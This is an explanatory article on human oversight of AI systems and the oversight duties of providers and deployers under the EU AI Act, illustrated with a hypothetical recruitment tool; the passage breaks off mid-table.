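# Human oversight of AI systems: working capability, written commitment and the duties in the EU AI Act

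## How working oversight differs from a written commitment

Human oversight of an AI system is the work of monitoring the system in use and intervening to reduce its risks. An organisation assigns this work to particular people, its overseers, who might correct a single output, halt the system or report a problem to its developers. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, is making such oversight a legal duty for certain systems. An organisation can promise oversight in one sentence, but whether its overseers can notice an error in time, judge it and stop it depends on conditions that the sentence may not mention. A small worked example shows these conditions.

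In a hypothetical example, an employer receives 1,200 job applications a day. An AI system reads each one and recommends "advance" or "reject". It is wrong 5% of the time, or 60 times a day. Two overseers each have six working hours a day. The employer's policy is that "a human reviews every decision".

In this illustration, the overseers have 12 hours between them, which gives each application 36 seconds, with no allowance for writing anything down. They could comply with the policy at that pace, or by opening each case and clicking "confirm". An overseer who did the latter would be right 95 times in 100 and would let through all 60 errors. The policy does not specify whether overseers see the application itself or only the recommendation, whether they look before or after the rejection email is sent, or whether they may reverse a recommendation without asking a manager. It also treats both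 kinds of error alike. An interviewer may notice a weak candidate who advances, but if the overseer misses a strong candidate whom the system rejected, probably nobody will find the mistake.

A *written commitment* is a policy, procedure or manual in which an organisation states that humans oversee a system, whether or not they can. *Oversight capability* is what the overseers can detect, judge, change and stop, given the system, their time and their authority. The employer has shown a written commitment, which is almost no evidence of oversight capability.

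Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, use the title term, modelled on "greenwashing", for passing off a written commitment to human oversight as working oversight. They apply it to writers and vendors who use the phrase "human in the loop" to reassure, without explaining what the human does or what difference it makes. (Properly, the phrase means that an output takes effect only after a person acts on it.) They draw on Ben Green's earlier argument that oversight policies allow public agencies to adopt flawed algorithms and then escape accountability for the harm. The paper is mainly about language, and their own survey of what people in these roles do is still only planned. But they make a good recommendation, which is to ask what effect the person has and whether there is any evidence of it.

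### What oversight has to achieve

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. The definition came out of a cross-disciplinary research seminar in 2025. It requires one or more people to monitor the system's operation and output, and to intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. Oversight is deliberate in the sense that an organisation has to designate people for it, train them and give them a place in its structure. The organisation may also divide the work, so that one person checks individual outputs while another watches how the system behaves over months.

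Under this definition, oversight is judged by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. For the illustrative employer, this depends on how many of the 60 applicants with a wrong recommendation end up with the right decision, and how much damage the remaining errors do. The employer's 1,200 reviews a day are the most convenient measure available, but they show only how much reviewing takes place.

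Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways in which oversight can reduce harm, each more demanding than the one before.

- **Handover.** The human takes over when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence. For the employer this might mean a CV in a format that the software cannot read, or a foreign qualification that it has never met. The overseer needs enough awareness of the situation to take over safely, and somebody or something has to raise the flag.
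- **Error detection.** The human identifies inadequate behaviour in a system that appears to be working and decides whether to override it, that is, to replace or reverse its output. Here no flag goes up. The 60 wrong recommendations look like the other 1,140, and success depends on whether the errors are detectable at all, whether these overseers can spot them and whether the available interventions work.
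- **Synergy.** The human overrides wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone, up to the point where human and system together do better than either would alone.

Overseers can catch most of a system's errors without achieving synergy. Suppose, for illustration, that the two overseers catch 40 of the 60 wrong recommendations but wrongly reverse 40 of the 1,140 correct ones on the same day. The day still ends with 60 wrong decisions, and in 40 of them the harm has moved to different applicants. An employer that counts only the errors its overseers catch will miss the ones they introduce.

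Wilson and colleagues cite a review of over a hundred studies of decision systems, in which combinations of humans and AI performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The combinations lost performance in decision tasks and where the AI already outperformed the humans, but gained in creation tasks. Sorting applicants is a decision task, so an employer that bought its tool because the tool outperforms its recruiters has particular reason to check whether the recruiters' overrides help. Handover and error detection can still be useful, since a person who catches a rare and severe error may be worth having even if average accuracy falls somewhat. But an employer cannot assume that simply having a reviewer brings a benefit.

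### Four conditions for an effective overseer

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues from the purpose of oversight that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold. To avert a risk reliably, a person must have an available action that would avert it (causal power), know that the risk is imminent and which action would help (epistemic access), be able to bring themselves to act (self-control), and want to act (fitting intentions). On this account, strength in three conditions does not make up for the absence of the fourth.

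**Causal power** is the power to establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant part of the world, here the applicant's outcome. How much of it an overseer needs depends on the system. A factory robot may need a stop button, whereas for a tool that assesses university applications it might be enough that the overseer can disregard an output and report the problem to the supplier. The employer's tool resembles the university one. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to make a difference. An override button is a pseudo-option if pressing it records the overseer's disagreement but the rejection email goes out regardless. An override that is available only for a moment can also leave the overseer unable to change the outcome, because people will often miss it.

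**Epistemic access** is sufficient, though not necessarily perfect, knowledge of the decision situation. The overseer should understand what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. But 36 seconds (illustrative) is short for reading a CV, let alone comparing it with the demands of the job, and an overseer who sees only a score has nothing to compare it with. Sterz and colleagues mention one remedy from hiring, a support tool that identifies applicants whom the system has obviously assessed fairly, which leaves fewer cases for the human. If the tool set aside 900 of the 1,200 applications, the other 300 would get 144 seconds each (illustrative), but no human would check the 900 for errors. The employer would also breach its own policy that a human reviews every decision, even though its oversight might well have improved.

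An overseer may have a working override and full information and still fail for lack of **self-control**, the ability to decide on any course of action open to them and follow it through. A dull job can weaken anyone's self-control. The paper's main example is a person who watches a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where so little happens that anyone's mind would wander. Exhaustion also weakens self-control. Each of the employer's overseers reviews 600 applications a day, and the policy depends on the last review being as good as the first. About 570 of the 600 recommendations are correct (illustrative figures), and a long run of correct outputs encourages automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output without enough checking.

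**Fitting intentions** are intentions that suit the role, which for an overseer means intending to mitigate risks while giving due weight to other interests. Malice is the extreme case of unfitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues give a more ordinary example, also from hiring, in which a manager has to guard against unfairness but also invite only the best candidates to interview. These aims conflict when the only way to correct an unfairness is to invite somebody who looks less suitable on paper. The illustrative employer could create a similar conflict without noticing, for instance by rewarding its overseers for the number of applications they clear in an hour. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) takes up the same four conditions and adds advice from research on work design. It concedes that designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions, but holds that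 motivating and satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

These conditions come from conceptual argument, and meeting them does not show how many errors a given overseer will catch. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and deliberately leave open how much of each condition is enough in a given setting. Their account is most useful for diagnosis. If the employer's overseers are missing errors, the cause may be a broken override or a tired reader. Those problems need different remedies, and more training will fix neither of them.

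### What a written commitment can and cannot supply

The paperwork is still useful. If oversight has to be deliberate, someone must be able to find out who the overseers are, what they may do and whom they report to, and the obvious way to ensure that is to write it down. A written procedure also makes practice repeatable. Two overseers who follow the same rule about foreign qualifications will treat similar applicants alike, and their replacements can do the same.

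A commitment is even more useful when it is specific enough to be shown false. Suppose the employer wrote instead that an overseer spends at least three minutes on each application before the result goes out, and may reverse the recommendation without anyone's approval. At 1,200 applications a day, the reviews would take 60 hours, or ten overseers working six hours each (illustrative). The employer has two. The new wording reveals a shortage that the original policy concealed, but the employer would still have to hire eight more overseers to fix it.

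A document also cannot make someone fully responsible for an outcome. According to Sterz and colleagues, a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control with respect to it. A policy that names an overseer as responsible without providing these conditions creates what Gaube and colleagues describe as an illusion of human control, in which people carry the responsibility for preventing harm but lack the agency to prevent it. Some experimental evidence suggests that people in this position notice it. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of a simulated oversight task that ended in a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants with one. The study measured perceptions, not how well either group would oversee a real system.

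Written rules can even reduce capability. An employer might reasonably require a short report after every override to hold overseers accountable. Sterz and colleagues expect such accountability to make people more attentive in some cases, but they also point out that an overseer who doubts they could explain an override may let the output stand, because agreeing with the system requires no report.

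Thokozile Phiri (2026), in *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a forum hosted by the European Commission, also distinguishes between documenting that oversight occurred and demonstrating what it looked like at a particular decision. This is a practitioner's opinion, not the Commission's view, but the employer's case supports the distinction, because records of 1,200 approvals a day would look the same whether or not the overseers had read the applications.

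### Where the AI Act comes in

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The European Commission's overview page *AI Act* gives CV-sorting software as an example of high risk. A *high-risk AI system* must meet the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 of the Act. A system is high-risk either because of its use (Annex III lists the uses) or because of its role in a product that other EU safety laws already regulate (Annex I lists those laws). Article 14 requires human oversight.

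A hiring tool can be high-risk even if a human reviews its output. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of worked cases, classes a candidate-ranking tool as high-risk even though recruiters "retain discretion to review, override, or supplement" its recommendations, because its scores remain a primary input to the decision. Another case is a background-checking tool whose output heavily influences who advances, although human review is formally part of the process. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* interprets the Commission's draft guidelines to mean that human involvement alone does not change the classification, though it can help to show that a system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Software that only schedules interviews is an example of such a task.

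The Act divides its duties mainly between providers and deployers. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended text, reproduces both definitions. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. If the illustrative employer licenses its tool from a software company, the company is the provider and the employer is the deployer. If the employer built the tool for itself and put it into service under its own name, it would be both. Oversight depends on both roles, because the provider decides whether the system has an override button and the deployer decides whether staff have time to use it.

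The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act to postpone them. Its recitals cite the late arrival of technical standards and the slow establishment of national authorities. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of the regulated products in Annex I.

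The Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market or in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly from that date on. Under the recitals, this grace period attaches to the type and model, so if one unit was lawfully sold in time, later units of the same design are also covered. The employer could therefore keep using an older recruitment tool after December 2027 without the high-risk duties applying to it, as long as the design stays the same. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

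## What the AI Act requires of providers and deployers

The articles of the AI Act that matter most for human oversight are Article 14, which sets out what the provider must build, and Article 26, which sets out what the deployer must do with it. Neither sets a numerical standard for how well oversight must work, such as a minimum time per case or a maximum share of missed errors, so much depends on how authorities and courts interpret a few phrases. The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties without rewriting them. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the obligations as unchanged, and the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, current to 27 July 2026, shows no amendment to that article.

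### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design and develop a high-risk system so that "natural persons" can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The design must include suitable human-machine interface tools, meaning the screens, alerts and controls people use to follow the system and act on it. The overseer must be human. In *Human oversight of AI systems* (In Principle), Krzysztof Wojdyło, a lawyer at Wardyński & Partners, accepts that other software may help the overseer, for instance by gathering information about what the system is doing, but not that it may replace the overseer's own awareness.

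A non-binding guide to the article by AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, assigns responsibility for the interface to the provider. Its example is a system that proposes public aid for families. The officials who grant the aid should see, in plain language, how accurate the predictions have been and whether similar families received similar proposals, while technicians need the same information in technical form. An equivalent screen for the recruitment tool would show overseers the current applicant's score and how the tool had treated comparable applicants.

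Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. For job applicants, the right most obviously at stake is equal treatment. The provider has to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose, and it can easily foresee that a busy employer will let rejections go out overnight without review. Oversight matters "in particular" for risks that persist even though the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. This wording suggests that a provider should not rely on human checks instead of fixing a poor model.

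Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider may build measures into the system, identify measures before release for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

Paragraph 4 lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate", with the system as the provider delivers it:

- (a) understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect and address anomalies and unexpected performance;
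- (b) remain aware of the possible tendency towards automation bias;
- (c) interpret its output correctly;
- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

If point (d) required every provider to make every output reversible, the Act would in effect ban systems whose outputs nobody can reverse. Wojdyło points out that many high-risk systems produce such outputs, including some in critical infrastructure, so he treats the options in (d) as alternatives. The power to undo an output is enough where people can undo it. Otherwise, somebody must see every such case in advance and be able to decide against using the system before the output takes effect. He imagines software that watches several thousand students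 during an exam and can remove a student for cheating. A removed student loses the chance to sit the exam, so the overseer needs to see each proposed removal beforehand, with enough time to examine it. A rejected job applicant is in much the same position once the employer has filled the post.

Paragraph 5 applies only to remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have each verified it. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Wojdyło reads paragraph 5 as the one place where Article 14 expressly imposes a human-in-the-loop arrangement. The Act does not specify which oversight arrangement to use for recruitment.

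Recital 73 explains the article. Recitals are the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law; courts use them to interpret its articles, but they create no duties by themselves. According to Recital 73, people should be able to oversee a system's functioning, ensure that others use it as intended and see that its impacts "are addressed over the system's lifecycle". Where appropriate, the measures should include built-in constraints that the system cannot override, and should ensure that the system responds to its human operator. Mechanisms should also guide and inform overseers about whether, when and how to intervene. The recital is somewhat more concrete than the article about what a provider might build, but less definite about when a provider should build it.

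### What the deployer must do under Article 26

A deployer must take appropriate technical and organisational measures to use the system according to the provider's instructions (Article 26(1)). It must assign human oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Article 26(2)). It remains free to organise its own resources and activities when it carries out the measures the provider has indicated (Article 26(3)).

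The four attributes in Article 26(2) correspond fairly well to Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for an effective overseer. Authority is part of causal power, and competence and training contribute to epistemic access. Support could cover much of what sustains self-control, such as breaks, a tolerable caseload and a colleague to consult. However, the Act does not define support, and an employer might claim to have provided it by setting up a help desk. Overseers who have 36 seconds per application (an illustrative figure) should surely be regarded as lacking the necessary support, since they have no time to use their competence. Article 26(2) has no equivalent of the remaining condition, fitting intentions, so an employer that rewards its overseers for speed might still satisfy all four attributes on paper.

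Article 26(5) also requires the deployer to monitor the system's operation on the basis of the instructions and pass relevant information to the provider. If the deployer has reason to consider that use in line with the instructions may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend use of the system. Suspension is easy to write into a procedure, but it would leave the illustrative employer with two people to handle 1,200 applications a day without the tool. A manager who sees no other way to keep recruiting will therefore be tempted to conclude that there is no reason for concern.

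The Act does not expressly require deployers to ensure that people effectively oversee the system. Read literally, Article 26(2) specifies who should oversee it but not whether anyone must. Wojdyło, writing in *In Principle*, calls this an essential defect. He concedes that a deployer could use it to argue that oversight is not always required, since Article 26(3) mentions the deployer's freedom to organise, and Article 14(5) would hardly need to demand human verification for biometric systems if the Act already required oversight everywhere.

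He nevertheless rejects that reading, for convincing reasons. Article 13(3)(d) obliges the provider to describe the oversight measures in the instructions for use, and Article 26(1) obliges the deployer to follow those instructions, so the deployer has to carry out the measures. Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights and to describe how they implement oversight, which would make little sense if oversight were optional. The recitals treat oversight as necessary for mitigating risk. If the provider's instructions do not mention oversight, the argument from Article 26(1) fails, and the duty has to come from Article 26(2), read as requiring deployers to appoint overseers as well as describing them. An employer that receives such instructions should ask the provider for the missing part, because the provider has broken Article 13.

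A deployer can also become a provider without meaning to. In the part on general principles of its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the European Commission recalls that under Article 25(1) a company can take on the provider's obligations by putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, substantially modifying such a system, or changing the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose the employer had no recruitment tool and told a general-purpose chatbot to rank its applicants, although the chatbot's supplier had clearly and consistently excluded that use. The employer would have changed the intended purpose, and Article 14 would apply to the employer directly. If the supplier had instead marketed the chatbot as suitable for almost anything, the draft would treat recruitment as part of the intended purpose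 from the start, even if a line in the terms of service excluded it.

### How a duty about use becomes a duty across the lifecycle

Article 14 concerns the period in which a system is in use. Read together with neighbouring articles, but not alone, it creates a duty to investigate after release why overseers keep missing the same kind of error, and to redesign the screen that causes them to miss it.

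Before release, the software company that supplies the recruitment tool must run a risk-management process under Article 9, and it must repeat the process throughout the system's life. It should use this process to discover, for example, that the tool marks down applicants with career breaks, and to decide what to fix in the model and what to leave to an overseer. Article 17 requires a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for doing this work consistently. At delivery, the software company must explain to the employer, in the instructions required by Article 13, what the overseers should do and how to interpret the output. The tool must be able to log events automatically while it runs (Article 12), and the employer must monitor it (Article 26). Article 72 requires the software company to collect and analyse data on how the tool performs after release. If the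 data show that overseers at several employers approve nearly every rejection of someone with a career break, the software company must include this finding in its risk management under Article 9 and consider whether its oversight measures still work.

The sequence depends on the employer and the software company sharing information, though their interests differ. The software company can change the screen but may never see anyone use it, and the employer, which knows how its overseers behave, may not want to disclose this.

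### What a document can supply, clause by clause

Much of the AI Act requires written documentation, so providers and deployers will have many documents to show. The middle column of the table lists what must exist in the system or organisation, and the right-hand column lists the most that a document can contribute by itself.

| Clause | What must exist in the system or organisation | What a document alone can supply |
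|---|---|---|
| Article 14(1) | An interface through which people can follow and control the system while it runs | A manual that describes the interface |
| Article 14(2) | Oversight directed at the system's actual risks, including foreseeable misuse | A list of risks, with a measure against each |
| Article 14(3) | Measures that work in the system, in the deployer's organisation or in both | A list of the measures and the reasons for choosing them |
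| Article 14(4)(a) | Overseers who know the system's limits and can notice when it behaves oddly | A statement of known limits and error rates |
| Article 14(4)(b) | Overseers who keep automation bias in mind as they work | A warning and training material |
| Article 14(4)(c) | Overseers who draw the right conclusion from an output | An explanation of what each score means |
| Article 14(4)(d) | A way to set an output aside, or do without the system, that changes what happens to the person affected | A rule on who may override, and when |
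| Article 14(4)(e) | A stop control that works, and a safe state for the system to halt in | Instructions for stopping the system |
| Article 14(5) | Two competent people who each verify a remote biometric match | A rule that requires both checks |
| Article 26(1) | Working practices that keep use within the provider's instructions | The instructions and an internal policy |
| Article 26(2) | People with competence, training, authority and support | Appointments, a grant of authority and training records |
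| Article 26(5) | Somebody who watches the system, and an organisation able to suspend it | A monitoring plan, contact details and a suspension procedure |

Some documents contribute much more to oversight than others. A clear explanation of a score may provide most of what an overseer needs to interpret it correctly. A written grant of authority does confer authority, though it may lose its effect if a manager reprimands the first person who uses it. A manual for a stop button contributes nothing if the button does not work. AESIA lists 32 documents that can help to show compliance, including interface manuals, a governance model from each party and a description of the stop mechanism. As the guide describes them, none of the 32 records whether overseers caught any errors.

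### Does "effectively overseen" demand results?

The provider's duty could end once it delivers a system that people can oversee, or the word "effectively" could mean that oversight must reduce harm. The difference matters to the software company if its customers' overseers approve everything.

The wording favours the provider. It must build systems that people *can* oversee. Paragraph 4 says the overseers "are enabled" to do various things, and paragraph 2 says oversight shall *aim* to prevent or minimise risks, which is less than a duty to succeed. Favouring the provider is also fair, because the software company does not hire the employer's overseers, set their hours or decide which of them to promote. Wojdyło observes that the Act does not even expressly require a provider to build a system that will not run unsupervised.

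If a screen and an override button were enough for a system to be "effectively overseen", the word "effectively" would add nothing. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) interpret the phrase as requiring genuine capacity. They define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor operations consciously and intervene where necessary, so as to reduce the risks from AI substantially. This definition excludes a person who has to click "approve" on every decision and does so without judgement. Baum and Laux say they are proposing a general taxonomy, not expounding the Act's own terms. They also acknowledge that a threshold for effectiveness is difficult to specify when there is no ground truth for "safe enough".

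Their notion of capacity nevertheless suggests a reading that fits both "can" and "effectively". On this reading, the provider must deliver a system with which suitably prepared people, working in the conditions for which the provider intended it, would reduce harm, but it does not have to guarantee that harm falls at every customer. The legal definition of "intended purpose", as the European Commission quotes it in the draft guidelines, helps identify those conditions because it includes "the specific context and conditions of use" that the provider specifies in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material.

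Suppose the software company promises in its brochure that two people can supervise 1,200 applications a day. That makes 36 seconds per application a condition of use. If trained people working at that pace catch almost none of the 60 daily errors (illustrative figures), it is hard to see how anyone can effectively oversee the system. If the instructions call for ten overseers and the employer appoints two, the employer is at fault under Article 26. On this reading, a provider needs evidence from people using the system, because its design documents cannot show what people notice.

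### Leaving the measures to the deployer

Article 14(3) allows "either one or both" types of measure, so a provider might conclude that it may build in no measures and instead write a list of tasks for its customers. This is the natural meaning of "either", and it is sensible for some systems. If a recruitment tool only produces a ranked list, the recruiter can ignore the list, and a built-in override would add little. The phrase "when technically feasible" appears only in the description of built-in measures. A provider could argue that the phrase describes one of two permitted options, and that nothing obliges it to choose that option whenever it is feasible.

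Three other provisions limit this argument. Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design and develop the system for effective oversight, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", and only the provider can do that. Paragraph 4 applies to the system as the provider delivers it. If pressing "override" does not stop the rejection email, the employer cannot fix the fault by instructing its staff. Finally, the provider must identify even measures of the second type before release, so measures that the deployer devises later do not qualify.

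The third limit is Article 9(5), which sets an order for risk measures. The provider should first eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible. For risks it cannot eliminate, it should implement mitigation and control measures where appropriate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

This argument is good but easy to overstate, because designing a risk out of the system is different from building oversight into it. If the software company retrains its model so that it no longer marks down career breaks, the company has followed the first step of Article 9(5) but has done nothing about oversight. An override button belongs with the control measures in the second step because it does not eliminate any risk. So under Article 9(5), a provider may not use human oversight in place of feasible improvements to the system, but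 the article does not strictly settle whether the remaining oversight should be a software feature or a task for staff.

"Either one or both" therefore probably leaves the provider a choice, though a narrower one than the phrase suggests. On this reading, the provider can leave staffing, scheduling and escalation to the employer, since it cannot build those. It can also choose between, for example, software that holds every rejection until somebody confirms it and an instruction to the employer to send rejections a day later, as long as the instruction would work as well. It cannot leave to the employer anything that only a change in the software can provide. AESIA divides the work similarly. The provider supplies the interface, the technical means for each level of autonomy and the mechanism for interrupting the system, while the deployer decides how much autonomy to grant and adapts the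 procedures to its organisation.

### How far proportionality limits the duty

The overseer's abilities in Article 14(4) apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and recital 73 includes the phrase "where appropriate". A provider of a fast, high-volume system can reasonably argue from these words for less human oversight, because review by people is slow. If the employer needs 60 hours of review a day (the illustrative figure for three minutes per application), a tool it bought to save time may no longer be worth having. On this argument, a legislator that wanted that result would probably not have added "proportionate". Wojdyło himself infers from "where appropriate" that the legislator did not intend to require every provider of a high-risk system to include the functions in recital 73.

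*In Principle* takes "proportionate" to concern the intensity of oversight. A system that poses small risks might need monitoring only at intervals, whereas one with far-reaching autonomy and serious effects might need constant monitoring. The paper takes "appropriate" to concern the form of a measure and its fit with the system. For instance, a provider might be allowed to omit the option of not using the system in a particular case if people can easily undo its effects. But the paper holds that neither word allows a provider to abandon the purpose of a measure. People must still actually oversee the system and be able to halt it, and it must still be possible to prevent or reverse undesirable effects. If a system's architecture hinders this, the provider should change the architecture. The paper accepts that real oversight will make some systems less efficient.

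The structure of the article supports him. The qualifying words appear in paragraph 4, which lists what overseers must be able to do "for the purpose of implementing" the earlier paragraphs. Paragraph 1, which requires effective oversight, has no such qualification, and a recital cannot remove a duty that the article imposes. Proportionality can also increase a provider's burden, since grave risks require strong measures and every system subject to Article 14 is already classed as high-risk.

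For the recruitment tool, proportionality would therefore allow the employer and its supplier to put more effort into some decisions than others. The overseers might read every rejection closely and only sample the recommendations to advance, since later interviews cannot correct a wrong rejection. The number of applications would justify dividing the work this way, but not accepting 36 seconds of attention for a decision that may deny someone a job. Wojdyło acknowledges that his is only one possible interpretation, and it remains an open question how a court would judge a system that cannot be closely reviewed at any affordable cost.

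### Is it enough to be aware of automation bias?

Article 14(4)(b) is the mildest item in its list. The others require that overseers be able to understand, monitor, interpret, decide or intervene, while this one requires only that they be able to "remain aware" of a possible tendency to over-rely on the system. A provider could reasonably argue that the legislator chose this modest wording on purpose, since it could have required providers to prevent over-reliance. The provider could add that nobody knows how to eliminate automation bias, and that a software company can warn its customers' staff, explain the problem and recommend training, but cannot control how they think.

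This interpretation of point (b) is largely right, but "remain" implies awareness that lasts while people work. A warning on page 40 of a manual, or a slide in an induction course two years ago, is therefore unlikely to meet even the modest standard. The provider has to deliver the system in a way that keeps people aware of the problem as they use it.

The argument fails if the provider treats point (b) as its whole duty on automation bias. An overseer who confirms 600 recommendations a day without reading the applications is not detecting anomalies under point (a) and has no occasion to override the system under point (d). The system then fails the test in paragraph 1, even if the overseer is aware of automation bias and can define it perfectly.

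Official guidance from AESIA already goes further than a warning. It recommends training with an assessment to check that people have absorbed it, and a "forced error" mode that makes the system produce wrong outputs in a test environment so that the deployer can see who notices. Baum and Laux suggest designing the system to show overseers where their judgement departs from an independent benchmark. The Act names none of these techniques, and a provider may use others. But a provider that relies on awareness alone will need to explain why it expects awareness to change what overseers do.

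### Why a nominal human is not enough: the GDPR and *SCHUFA*

The employer is also subject to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, which treats human involvement differently. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A decision in which a human takes part is not based solely on automated processing, so organisations have an incentive to put a human somewhere in the process and say that the article no longer applies.

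Baum and Laux explain the contrast with the AI Act in causal terms, using a distinction from Laux's 2024 article. A human in the loop is *constitutive* of a decision, because no decision is made without that person's contribution. A human on the loop is *corrective*, because the system would produce its output anyway but the person can prevent or change it. Article 22 is most naturally read as requiring a human in the loop, and an employee who approves everything is still in the loop. Article 14 requires a person who is able and prepared to correct the system, so a well-run arrangement in which people do not handle every decision may protect applicants better than one in which they approve each of them. Baum and Laux warn that people who fill both roles, as the employer's overseers do, may lose the critical distance that oversight needs because they work inside the process.

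Their contrast rests on the wording of Article 22, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has since made the article harder to avoid. *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, concerned a German credit agency that calculated how likely a person was to repay a loan and sent the score to lenders. A lender had refused an applicant a loan after receiving her score. In the agency's view, it had only supplied information, and the lender made any decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. It reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection between the company that calculates the score and the company that formally decides.

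The court did not say how much human review is enough, and the case concerned two separate companies, whereas the illustrative employer runs the tool itself. But the court's reasoning could count against an employer whose overseers confirm almost every recommendation. They could fairly be said to draw strongly on the recommendation, and the final click would then do little to show that a human took the decision. If Article 22 applies, the employer may use the tool for such decisions only if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the applicant has explicitly consented. If the employer relies on a contract or on consent, it must also give applicants at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. These duties come in addition to those in the AI Act.

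### Human involvement and the high-risk class

Adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the AI Act's high-risk class. The draft guidelines that the European Commission published on 19 May 2026 confirm this, as its worked examples for recruitment had already implied. Classification under Annex III depends on whether the system's intended purpose includes one of the listed uses. A human reviewer does not change that purpose, so the Commission concludes in the draft that human involvement "has no effect on the classification". The Act requires oversight of a system because the system is high-risk, so it would be circular if promising oversight removed it from the class.

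Human involvement can matter only for the exemption in Article 6(3), which a provider may use for a system with a use listed in Annex III if it can demonstrate at least one of four conditions. These include the narrow procedural and preparatory tasks already mentioned, and improving the result of a completed human activity. How people work with the system may serve as evidence for one of these conditions, but merely requiring human review does not. The exemption is also unavailable to any system that performs profiling, which broadly means evaluating personal aspects of an individual by automated processing of their data. A tool that assesses applicants from their CVs almost certainly does this, so the software company could not use the exemption however many recruiters its customers employed. It also could not easily avoid this by splitting the tool into harmless-looking modules, because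 under the draft, components that together influence a decision about an individual count as one system.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. They also appear to be still in draft, since Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), dated 12 November, calls the Commission's classification guidance a draft. The guidelines cover only whether a system is high-risk. The European Commission promises further guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and on the obligations of providers and deployers, which would be the place to look for its view of "effectively overseen" or "either one or both". It had apparently published none of these by mid-November 2026, a little over a year before the duties begin to apply to recruitment.

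## Deciding who oversees, at what point and with how much time

The AI Act requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks", but it does not specify whether a person must approve each output or may step in only when something looks wrong. Policy documents usually describe the choice with three terms, all of which appear in the 2019 ethics guidelines written by an expert group and published by the European Commission. With a *human in the loop*, the illustrative employer sends no rejection email until an overseer confirms it. With a *human on the loop*, the rejections go out at six o'clock unless an overseer has stopped them. *Human-in-command* means that people decide whether, when and how to use the system, and keep the final responsibility for critical decisions. A head of recruitment exercises this kind of control by refusing to use the tool for senior posts.

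Somebody should always be in command. AESIA treats this as a principle that applies whichever loop arrangement the deployer chooses for individual outputs.

### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux compare the constitutive role of a person in the loop to a gate and the corrective role of a person on the loop to a switch. A compulsory sign-off is a gate even if people give it routinely.

On an established scale of automation, there is one level at which a computer acts if the human approves, and the next at which it gives the human a limited time to veto. Suppose an employer still has 300 unread applications at the end of a busy day. If the system needs approval, 300 people are left waiting, whereas if it only allows time for a veto, it sends them results that nobody has checked.

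Baum and Laux also divide on-the-loop involvement by timing. Synchronous involvement comes early enough to change the decision in question, but it need not be instant. For example, the employer could hold the day's rejections overnight so that an overseer can review them before release. Asynchronous involvement, such as a weekly audit, can change only later decisions. Anticipatory involvement sets limits in advance and revises them based on experience. Nobody can correct a car's emergency braking while it happens, but a person can adjust how sensitive the brakes are. Similarly, the employer could prevent the tool from rejecting anyone who holds the professional licence that a job requires.

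### Three layers of oversight

An overseer who reads applications one at a time will struggle to see a pattern across thousands of them. Gaube and colleagues therefore argue for at least three layers of oversight. The table shows how these layers apply to recruitment.

| Layer | What overseers do | What they can catch | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
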